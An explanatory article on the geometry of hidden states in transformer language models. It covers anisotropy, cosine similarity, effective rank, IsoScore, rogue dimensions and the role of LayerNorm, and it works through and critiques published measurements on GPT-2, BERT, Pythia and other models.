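# The geometry of hidden states in large language models, and why it is still unexplained

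## What hidden states are and how their shape is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then changes the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Hidden states are vectors, or points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure how far apart they are, whether they point the same way, and how many directions they fill. In many models, the vectors for unrelated words point in similar directions, a vector changes little from one layer to the next, and large collections of vectors vary mainly along a few directions. Researchers have measured these patterns for years and can explain some of them, but they have no general account. *The Myth of Expert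 Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) calls the geometry of hidden states an open question "even in dense models", the ordinary kind, in which every token passes through the same weights.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small and old but has the same basic parts as its successors. Given the input "The cat sat on the", the model looks up "cat" in an embedding table, which holds one vector of 768 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the first hidden state of "cat". Meta's Llama models rotate vectors inside the attention step instead of adding a position vector.

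From here on the model only adds. The running sum for each token is the residual stream, and each of GPT-2's twelve layers adds to it twice. Wang and colleagues write the two additions like this, with X for the hidden states that enter a layer and Y for those that leave it:

H = X + Attention(Norm(X))

Y = H + FeedForward(Norm(H))

Attention is the only step in which information moves between tokens. The layer computes a query vector from the hidden state of "cat", and a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state of each token up to and including "cat". The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Later tokens are excluded, so the vector for "cat" can use information from "The" but not from "sat". The feed-forward block then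 processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Norm stands for a normalisation layer. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both rescale only the copy that enters the attention or feed-forward step, so the residual stream itself can grow. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged GPT-2's hidden states for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The mean of those averages had length 35 after the first layer and 379 after the twelfth. Rescaling also discards length,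 so what a layer adds depends on the direction of the incoming hidden state and hardly at all on its size, which is one good reason to compare hidden states by direction.

After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation layer and then the unembedding, a matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The scores at "cat" are for the token that follows "cat", so the model uses the hidden state of the final "the" to predict how the whole text continues.

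A mixture-of-experts model differs in the feed-forward step, where it has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router is a single matrix that computes one score per expert from the token's normalised hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts.

### Cosine similarity and the shared direction

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity:

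cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If vectors have no preferred direction, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so two random vectors often look rather similar. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions it is about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 between two random vectors would be very unlikely.

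An uneven spread of hidden states over directions is called anisotropy. Its most common measure is the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly sampled words from different contexts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2. Any other similarity has to be compared with this average. Suppose the hidden states of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word's hidden states barely vary with context, but if random words average 0.99, occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words are.

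How does an average of 0.6 come about? A common mean is enough. Write each hidden state as x = m + a, where m is the mean of all hidden states in the layer and a is whatever is particular to this token. The vectors a average to zero by construction. Let s² be their total variance: the average squared length of a, or equivalently the variances of all the coordinates added up. For a second token write y = m + b. Then

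x·y = |m|² + m·b + a·m + a·b

If a and b are independent, the last three terms average to zero and the expected dot product is |m|². By the same reasoning the expected squared length of x is |m|² + s². When the variance is spread over many coordinates, actual lengths stay close to that value, and one average can be divided by the other:

average cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²)

If vectors have 768 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and their mean has length 50, then s² is 768, |m|² is 2,500, and the expected cosine is 2,500 / 3,268, or about 0.765. These vectors are pure noise apart from their common mean. Subtracting that mean from every vector, which is called centring, reduces the average cosine to about 0, and the cosines of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.036, as before.

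Real hidden states come close to this. At layer 5 of GPT-2, Adler and colleagues report a mean of length 50.5 and a typical distance from it of 40.8, for which the formula gives 0.605. Their figures for layers 2 to 8 all give values between 0.60 and 0.62, and Ethayarajh reports "roughly 0.6" for the same layers. The match is closer than it should be, because Adler and colleagues measured averages per token type, which leave out how much one word varies between contexts. Including that variation would make s larger and the predicted cosine lower. Still, a shared mean of about the observed size plausibly accounts for most of the effect.

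The average cosine depends on the length of the mean relative to the spread. Between layers 2 and 8 of GPT-2, the mean grows by 70 percent and the spread grows in proportion, so the cosine hardly changes. This may help explain a result in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), which tested whether the average cosine rises and falls with the length of the mean across a model's layers. It generally did in models that work on word pieces, but not in GPT-2 or in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the cosine alongside a better measure than the length of the mean alone, the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. If all the vectors are about equally long, the square of this ratio is the formula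 above.

An average cosine near zero after centring does not show that hidden states are evenly spread. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. Expanding that square shows that the dot products between different vectors must exactly cancel the squared lengths. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, uses this to show that K centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K−1), whatever their arrangement. For 1,000 vectors, that is about −0.001. Abrahao withdraws earlier results of their own for this reason.

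Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, had already objected to the average cosine as a measure of anisotropy. They define a cloud of points as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever the cloud sits relative to the origin. The average cosine does depend on position, so it can give the opposite result. A round ball of points far from the origin is isotropic by their definition but has an average cosine near 1. Points spread along a line through the origin, half on each side, have an average cosine of 0, even though they vary in only one direction. Rudman and colleagues found that the mean of GPT-2's hidden states is far from the origin, with individual coordinates as low as −32 and as high as 198.

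Their own score, IsoScore, compares the variances along the cloud's principal directions with a perfectly even distribution. It is 0 for a line, 1 for a ball, and (k−1)/(n−1) for a cloud that fills k of n dimensions evenly. The average cosine is still useful. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses it to measure how easily individual vectors can be told apart, and uses IsoScore to measure how much of the space they fill. But a high average cosine is evidence only of a shared direction.

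### Counting directions

To find out how many directions a cloud of hidden states fills, one starts from its covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix has d eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Each is the variance along one of d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the cloud is widest. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to one, and shares that add up to one have an entropy:

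matrix entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(matrix entropy)

With four shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The second value is close to 1 because the cloud is nearly a line, even though all four directions still carry some variance.

This definition is not settled. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes matrix entropy from the dot products between hidden states without first subtracting their mean, so the shared mean counts as a separate direction. In the example with 768 coordinates and a mean of length 50, the mean accounts for 77 percent of the total, and the effective rank is about 8, compared with 768 when the same vectors are centred.

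A second discrepancy is that recent papers citing Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition of effective rank apply the formula to different matrices. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the singular values of the hidden states themselves, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, which raises the effective rank. For example, if the eigenvalues have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the singular values have shares of roughly 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the effective rank rises from 1.18 to about 2.2.

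*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows how much this matters on a real model. Wang, a different Wang from the one who wrote the paper on experts, measured the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B in several ways on the same text. Qwen3-0.6B is a small model from Alibaba with 1,024 coordinates per hidden state. "Rescaled" means that Wang first gave every token's vector the same length.

| Layer | Hidden states | Effective rank from centred eigenvalues | Effective rank from uncentred singular values |
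|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | raw | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 of 28 | rescaled | 309 | 718 |
| last | raw | 193 | 771 |
| last | rescaled | 192 | 765 |

The states in the middle layer of one unmodified model therefore fill 1, 120, 309 or 718 directions, depending on how they are measured. The lowest figure, 1.06 before rounding, arises because a single direction carries 99.5 percent of the raw variance. Wang traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Rescaling stops those few long vectors from dominating the variance. It changes almost nothing at the last layer, because Wang took those states after the model's final normalisation layer, which had already rescaled them.

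Rescaling the vectors also links the two families of measures. If every vector has squared length d, then |m|² + s² = d, and the shared-mean formula is exact, so the average cosine equals 1 minus the total variance divided by d. A fall in the average cosine and a rise in the total variance are therefore the same finding.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the points within a small neighbourhood. Doubling the radius of a small ball around a point makes it hold about twice as many points if they lie along a curve, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 2^d times as many if they lie on a d-dimensional manifold. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, define intrinsic dimension by the limit of this growth rate as the ball shrinks to nothing. In practice, researchers estimate it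 from the distances between nearest neighbours.

Intrinsic dimension can be much lower than effective rank when hidden states lie on a curved shape. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but an effective rank of 2, because it spans two straight directions. A curve that winds through a hundred dimensions still has intrinsic dimension 1, but its effective rank may be close to a hundred. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the peak at 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden states have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. These estimates are consistent with an effective rank in the hundreds.

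### The choices behind every measurement

Two studies of "the geometry of layer 14" may have little in common, because each depends on four choices that researchers must make before computing anything.

Studies differ in which tokens they measure. Wang used every token of 256 passages, about 31,000 vectors. Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens within one prompt separately from the entropy across prompts, for which they averaged each prompt into a single vector. The effective rank of a 100-token prompt cannot exceed 100, however wide the model is. In the middle layers, the hidden state of the input's first token often has such a large norm that it dominates the rest, so ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality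 Reduction* often leaves it out.

The same post lists six places within one layer where a vector can be captured: after each of the two normalisation layers, after attention, after the feed-forward block, and in the residual stream after each of the two additions. The choice of place affects the measurement. Skean and colleagues found a marked dip in entropy in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open models. When they measured inside the layers, the dip appeared in the residual stream after the additions. The outputs of attention and of the feed-forward block, measured before the model added them to the residual stream, showed only mild compression.

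Hidden states can be measured before or after normalisation, and the table above shows how the choice affects the results. Either choice can be justified, because the raw residual stream is the vector the model carries forward, and the normalised copy is what the next attention or feed-forward step receives.

Centring the hidden states can change even the direction of a trend. Wang damaged Qwen3-0.6B by fine-tuning it with far too high a learning rate, in three runs with different random seeds, and tracked the effective rank computed from singular values. The effective rank fell in all three runs without centring but rose in two of them with it.

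### What an explanation would have to supply

Measuring a regularity in hidden states does not show what causes it. The cause could be the training data, the training objective, the architecture or the way the optimiser updates the weights, and telling these apart requires models that differ in only one of them. Comparisons of finished models rarely isolate one factor this way. Skean and colleagues found the entropy dip in Pythia but only mild changes in BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides. They also found the dip in an image model that predicts patches in order, and concluded that training to predict the next item drives it. That inference is reasonable, but it identifies a condition under which the dip occurs without explaining the mechanism. They leave the underlying causes to future research.

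According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it spoils comparisons based on similarity, but more recent work suggests that it may reflect a useful reduction in dimension. The shape alone doesn't establish either view. A shared direction might be essential to the model, harm it or have no effect, and researchers can test this by removing the direction and measuring how the model's predictions change.

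The hardest task is to predict the shape of a new model's hidden states before anyone measures them. Adler and colleagues come closer than most. They recorded the average attention from each common token to every other common token. From these averages, the model's weights and its input embeddings, they computed where each token's average hidden state should lie at every later layer, without fitting any parameters. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.91 in GPT-2 and 0.83 in Google's Gemma-2. A baseline that ran each token through the model without context scored 0.80 and 0.69.

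These scores are good, but they are computed after centring, so they do not test whether the method predicts the shared direction. The method also needs the weights and attention averages of a trained model. It predicts how the geometry develops from layer to layer given those weights, but does not explain why training produces them. For two Llama models, the predictions for single layers were as accurate as for other models, but the full run from the input embeddings failed.

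## Why random words looked almost identical in GPT-2

Word2Vec and GloVe, two methods popular before transformers, gave each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" had the same vector whether it meant the animal or the computer device. Newer models compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh asked whether BERT in effect has one vector for each sense of "mouse" or a different one for every context.

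Ethayarajh compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older type of network that processes text word by word in both directions. The sentences came from test sets for sentence similarity, and Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts. For each layer, Ethayarajh estimated the average cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled hidden states. In GPT-2, the average stayed at roughly 0.6 until layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Even unrelated words had hidden states that pointed in nearly the same direction, which Ethayarajh described as occupying a narrow cone.

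This was surprising because GPT-2 worked well even though its word vectors were all crowded together, while fixed word vectors work better when spread evenly. Other researchers had already improved fixed vectors on several tasks just by subtracting their mean.

### Adjusting for the cone

To measure how much a word's hidden state depends on context, Ethayarajh subtracted this average, as a baseline, from the similarity between the word's occurrences:

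SelfSim(w) = average cosine between occurrences of the word w in different contexts

Baseline = average cosine between randomly sampled words in the same layer

SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − Baseline

The adjusted score fell from lower to upper layers in all three models. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest scores even though they have few meanings, so the variety of a word's contexts seemed to matter more than its number of meanings. In GPT-2's last layer, the scores were close to 0, which Ethayarajh took to mean that these hidden states are almost as context-specific as they can be.

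That last reading has a problem. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the adjusted score cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. If random words average 0.99, no word can score above 0.01, so a word in that layer would have scored low even if its hidden state hardly depended on context.

Ethayarajh also concluded that anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it. The evidence was that almost all hidden layers had a higher average cosine than the input layer, which doesn't use context, and that upper layers were both more context-specific and more anisotropic. But many things besides the use of context change with depth. The conclusion also fits poorly with the paper's reports that BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last, and that earlier work had found anisotropy in Word2Vec's skip-gram vectors, which don't vary with context.

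### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

An average cosine can be high for very different reasons. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates and a mean of length 50, the direction of the mean doesn't affect the average cosine. Every coordinate might have a mean of about 1.8, or one coordinate might have a mean of 50 and the other 767 a mean of 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out which of these describes real models. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term separately over many random pairs of tokens u and v:

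contribution of coordinate i = average of uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The contributions add up exactly to the average cosine. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 percent of it.

They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through four transformers, 128 tokens at a time, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. The transformers were GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with a revised training recipe) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled order). All four have 12 layers and hidden states with 768 coordinates.

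In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between random words was 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97 percent of it. In XLNet's layer 11, the average was 0.981, and a single coordinate supplied 99.6 percent of it. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In Word2Vec and GloVe, the average was only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth of it.

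A single coordinate can make the cosine between most vectors high if it is much larger than the others. In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 therefore contributes about 32,400 to the squared length of a typical vector, and the others together contribute about 460. If coordinate 667 had the same value for every token, the average cosine would be about 0.99. The measured average was lower, at 0.884, because this coordinate also varies a great deal between tokens.

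That variation matters because a large coordinate that never changed would push all cosines towards 1 but leave the most similar pairs the most similar, so pairs could still be compared. To test whether the actual large coordinates also preserved these comparisons, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is 1 if the two sets of cosines have a perfect linear relation and 0 if they have none.

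| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the largest coordinate | Share of the largest three | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 5 | 0.517 | 32% | 73% | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
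| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Removing one of the 768 coordinates from BERT's layer 11 produces similarities almost unrelated to the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, most of the original pattern remains after removing one coordinate, but little remains after removing three. The effect is milder in GPT-2's middle layers, where similarity depends on more than the rogue dimensions.

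The values in the last column could be for removing either three or five coordinates. The published values for the two cases are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers, though not for Word2Vec and GloVe, so one set is probably an accidental copy of the other.

### How much the predictions depend on these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model relies mostly on the few coordinates that dominate similarity. They ablated one coordinate at a time by setting it to zero, then used the KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's probabilities for the predicted word moved from the original ones. They did this for each coordinate in each of the last four layers, over 10,000 predictions per model.

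In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant coordinates to zero changed the predictions very little. This is possible because a last-layer coordinate affects the prediction only through the unembedding, which multiplies it by a separate weight for each token in the vocabulary. If those weights are tiny, the coordinate barely changes the scores. If they are large but nearly equal, it shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, and softmax cancels any amount added to every score.

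The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions often affected the predictions more than an ordinary coordinate did. The test removed only one coordinate at a time, so removing several together could have a larger effect. Still, the test shows that a coordinate's share of the cosine doesn't reliably indicate its importance for the model.

The repair is simple. Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean μᵢ and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ, both computed over a large sample of tokens:

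zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none can dominate the cosine just because its values are large. To test whether this makes cosines more meaningful, Timkey and van Schijndel compared them with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They represented each word by the average of its hidden states in hundreds of sentences.

Standardisation brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still determine which pairs look similar after their means are subtracted. Earlier studies had found that the last layers of these models reflect word meaning badly, but after standardisation those layers matched human ratings about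 as well as the middle layers did. The last layers therefore already contained the information about word meaning, at least the part that survives averaging over many sentences.

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements with five coordinates removed. The average cosine was at most 0.25 in all layers of all models, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words, even in GPT-2's last layer. So the near-zero scores in that layer did not mean that the hidden states had lost the information about which word was being processed.

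They conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few outlying coordinates. For the last layers that is fair. It is too strong as a general statement, because an average of 0.25 is still high for vectors with more than 700 coordinates, where random directions would average 0. GPT-2's input layer is a clearer exception. Its average cosine is 0.484, and its three largest coordinates supply only 16 percent of that, so its shared direction is spread over many coordinates. (This is also hard to reconcile with the ceiling of 0.25, since removing five such coordinates could not lower the average that far.)

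The same figure is evidence against Ethayarajh's causal conclusion. GPT-2's input layer uses no context, but its average cosine is higher than those of layers 7, 8 and 9, which are between 0.46 and 0.47.

### Almost 1, or 0.885?

For GPT-2's last layer, Ethayarajh found an average cosine of almost 1, while Timkey and van Schijndel found 0.885. A likely explanation is sample size. Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs, found lower average cosines than earlier studies had, and attributed the difference to noise in samples as small as 1,000 pairs.

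Small samples are unlikely to explain why earlier estimates were higher. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so if their average is 0.885, their standard deviation is at most 0.47. The average of 1,000 independent pairs would then have a standard error of at most 0.015. An estimate of 0.99 would be at least seven standard errors too high, which would almost never happen by chance. Small random samples would also make some estimates too low, not make them consistently too high.

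A more plausible explanation is that the two papers sampled different kinds of text. Ethayarajh used words that recur in a collection of separate sentences, while Timkey and van Schijndel used all kinds of tokens, including punctuation, from long stretches of Wikipedia. Rogue dimensions react strongly to full stops and to the first position of an input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, hidden states at the first position have an average cosine above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.623 among tokens elsewhere. This effect is related to massive activations. The first position accounts for one token in ten in a ten-token sentence, but only one in 128 in a 128-token stretch of Wikipedia. Texts of different lengths could therefore give different averages, although these cosines do not cover the last layer.

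The software could also explain the difference. Ethayarajh used an earlier version of the library that supplied the models, and the cosine can change depending on whether the last layer's output is recorded before or after the final normalisation layer. Running both texts through the same code would distinguish between these explanations, which isn't possible from the published numbers alone.

### Clusters and stretched clouds

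Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that hidden states form isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, and argued that the states are isotropic within these. This is another possible explanation for why the models work well even though their hidden states as a whole are crowded into a narrow cone, because a model could still use many directions to tell apart the members of one cluster.

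The claim holds better for some models than for others. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) grouped hidden states into clusters, centred each cluster separately, and computed a score that is 1 for a perfectly even spread. With 20 clusters, the score rose from 0.000003 to 0.60 in RoBERTa and from 0.00005 to 0.26 in BERT. In GPT-2 it began at about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and never rose above about 10⁻⁴¹.

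The score compares sums of exponentials along different directions, so a single hidden state that extends about 400 units along one direction is enough to make it as small as 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The score therefore depends more on GPT-2's largest values than on its typical hidden states. A plot of the centred clusters is easier to interpret. It shows that GPT-2's hidden states lie along a line, so their average cosine is near 0 even though they are spread unevenly.

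IsoScore can detect this. Its value of (k − 1) / (n − 1) for a cloud that fills k of n dimensions evenly also holds for an uneven cloud, if one computes k from the variances v₁ to vₙ along the cloud's principal directions:

k = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

Every model that Rudman and colleagues tested scored below 0.18, which for 768 coordinates corresponds to fewer than about 140 directions. For GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT, the number was close to one. Scores did not fall noticeably from lower to upper layers, so this measure does not show the increase in anisotropy with depth that earlier studies had reported. Rudman and colleagues also point out that an uneven cloud need not be a narrow cone.

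Rogue dimensions also affect IsoScore. Suppose that of 768 uncorrelated coordinates, 767 have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000. Then k is about 1.16 and IsoScore is 0.0002, even though 767 of the coordinates have equal variance. Standardising the coordinates would raise IsoScore to 1. GPT-2's very low IsoScore may therefore come from the large variances of the same few coordinates whose large means produce its high cosine.

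An even spread may not be desirable anyway. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, is incompatible with clusters. It therefore conflicts with training a linear classifier, which works best when each class forms its own cluster. Ethayarajh had suggested that models might improve if training penalised anisotropy, but Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tried three ways of making the spread more even in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) and found no consistent gain. The most aggressive method raised one isotropy score for an English–Romanian translation model from 0.88 to a perfect 1.00, while translation quality fell from 26.2 to 22.9 on the standard BLEU scale. This result is only indirect evidence about the cone, because the method acts on the output word vectors, not the hidden states.

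*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) uses a version of IsoScore to make hidden states more or less isotropic during training, and reports that less isotropy improved performance on most of the tasks and models tested. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that the best level of isotropy for text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent a whole text, may depend on the task.

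By contrast, when Rajaee and Pilehvar removed dominant directions from GPT-2 after training, the correlation between its similarity scores and human ratings of sentence pairs rose from 0.25 to 0.56 on one benchmark, and to 0.62 when they chose the directions separately for each cluster. This fits the ablation results. The dominant directions make cosines a poor way for people to compare hidden states, but GPT-2 can work well with those directions in place because it never computes cosines between its own hidden states.

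### Where the coordinates come from

Three of the 768 coordinates were therefore largely responsible for the narrow cone in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that a rogue dimension tends to keep the same coordinate number from layer to layer, as one would expect if each layer adds to a running sum and nothing removes the large value. That explains why the dimension persists but not why training produces it, a question they did not try to answer.

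Timkey and van Schijndel list three partial explanations from other groups, all from 2021. Biś and colleagues focused on how often each token occurs, Kovaleva and colleagues on scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and Luo and colleagues on the vectors that encode position. Timkey and van Schijndel left it to later work to unify these explanations and to find out whether rogue dimensions are an accident of particular models or necessary for a model to perform well.

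## The Pythia models and the dispute over what causes anisotropy

Two papers from 2024 have contradictory titles, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* by Godey and colleagues and *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* by Machina and Mercer. Machina and Mercer presented the large Pythia models as a counterexample. EleutherAI released the Pythia family in many sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training.

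Godey and colleagues tested the view that anisotropy comes from the statistics of words, especially the many rare ones. If that view is right, transformers that work on characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. All five they tested on Wikipedia text had a high average cosine in at least one layer. The three that use only characters or bytes for both input and output (ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM) seemed even more anisotropic than the others. In speech transformers, which have no vocabulary of words, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer.

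The results for images fit the title less well. One image transformer, MiT, was isotropic, and another, ViT, had a low average cosine in every layer. Most of the convolutional networks were isotropic too, as one would expect if self-attention were the cause, but ResNet-50 was anisotropic despite having no self-attention. CvT, one of the isotropic networks in the convolutional group, is a hybrid that uses self-attention. The paper's discussion section makes the more careful claim that the distribution of the data is not solely responsible for anisotropy, and the experiments support that.

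### Before and after the final LayerNorm

Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy of the large Pythia models to their final LayerNorm, the step just before the unembedding. Two years later, Schulte and Rügamer measured Pythia-6.9B, the second largest of the family, and found an average cosine of about 0.8 between the last tokens of different prompts. On prompts from the same Wikipedia collection, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B averaged about 0.2. These averages hardly changed from layer to layer. By the shared-mean formula, a cosine of 0.8 means that the mean hidden state is about twice as long as the typical distance of hidden states from it, and a cosine of 0.2 means that it is half as long. Pythia-6.9B, a supposed exception to anisotropy, therefore has by far the largest mean of the three models relative to this distance.

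The two results are compatible, because Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of these figures. They did so because the final LayerNorm changes the states there drastically, and that is the step to which Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy. To see how one step could do this, it helps to write LayerNorm out in full. After the subtraction and division described earlier, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned bias bᵢ:

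yᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − average of x) / (standard deviation of x) + bᵢ

The LayerNorm applies the same gains and biases to every token. Suppose coordinate 5 averages 3 across tokens after the division. A gain of 1 and a bias of −3 would make its mean 0. If training set every bias this way, the LayerNorm would centre the hidden states, and the average cosine would fall from 0.8 to about 0 without any change in the layers below. A gain close to zero would also remove a rogue dimension.

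If this is what happens, Pythia's average cosine should fall steeply between the input and the output of the final LayerNorm on the same prompts. Schulte and Rügamer remark that this LayerNorm changes the states drastically, which is consistent with a fall but doesn't establish one. GPT-2 also ends in a LayerNorm with gains and biases, yet its last layer is extremely anisotropic, although those figures may have been measured before the LayerNorm. So the final LayerNorm makes isotropy possible but doesn't guarantee it, and it is unclear why training would lead to isotropy in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

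GPT-2's anisotropy may not be typical of language models. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) describes the anisotropy of the small and medium GPT-2 models as unusual but does not explain it. In the intermediate layers, however, GPT-Neo models were generally more anisotropic than GPT-2, and a small OPT model was less anisotropic than a larger one. In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that anisotropy in decoders, the transformers that predict the next token, is highest in the middle layers. Studies of the last layer and studies of the middle layers can therefore rank the same models differently.

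The values for Llama and Mistral also vary within those families. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.491 for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, at the layer it selected, and 0.997 for Gemma-3 1B. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, CodeLlama, a relative of Llama-3.1-8B, ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 across its layers. Texts about emotions, or pieces of source code, have more in common than random Wikipedia passages do, which alone may raise the cosine. The comparison of 0.8 with 0.2 is more informative because all three models processed the same kind of prompt.

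### Rare tokens and the softmax loss

The oldest explanation starts from the loss function. Let h be the final hidden state and eᵢ the vector for token i in the unembedding, so that the token's score is eᵢ·h, and let pᵢ be its probability after softmax. Training minimises −ln p for the correct token. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the vectors as follows:

correct token c: add η (1 − p_c) h

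every other token i: subtract η pᵢ h

Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that rare and unused tokens are almost never correct, so nearly every training update subtracts from their vectors, which drift away from the origin in a common direction. In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) pointed out that each training step subtracts from the vector of every token except the correct one. In their account, the vectors share a common component rather than occupying a narrow cone, and removing that component with a simple transformation restores isotropy.

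The subtractions add up over many steps only if the hidden states already share a direction. If h pointed in a random direction each time, the subtractions would largely cancel. Suppose instead that all hidden states are close to a common vector m. A token that makes up a fraction fᵢ of the text then receives an average push proportional to (fᵢ − pᵢ) m, where pᵢ is the average probability the model gives it. At the start of training, the model gives all tokens about the same probability, so pᵢ is too high for rare tokens, and these tokens move away from m until the predictions match the frequencies. The mechanism can therefore strengthen an existing shared direction, but something else has to create it.

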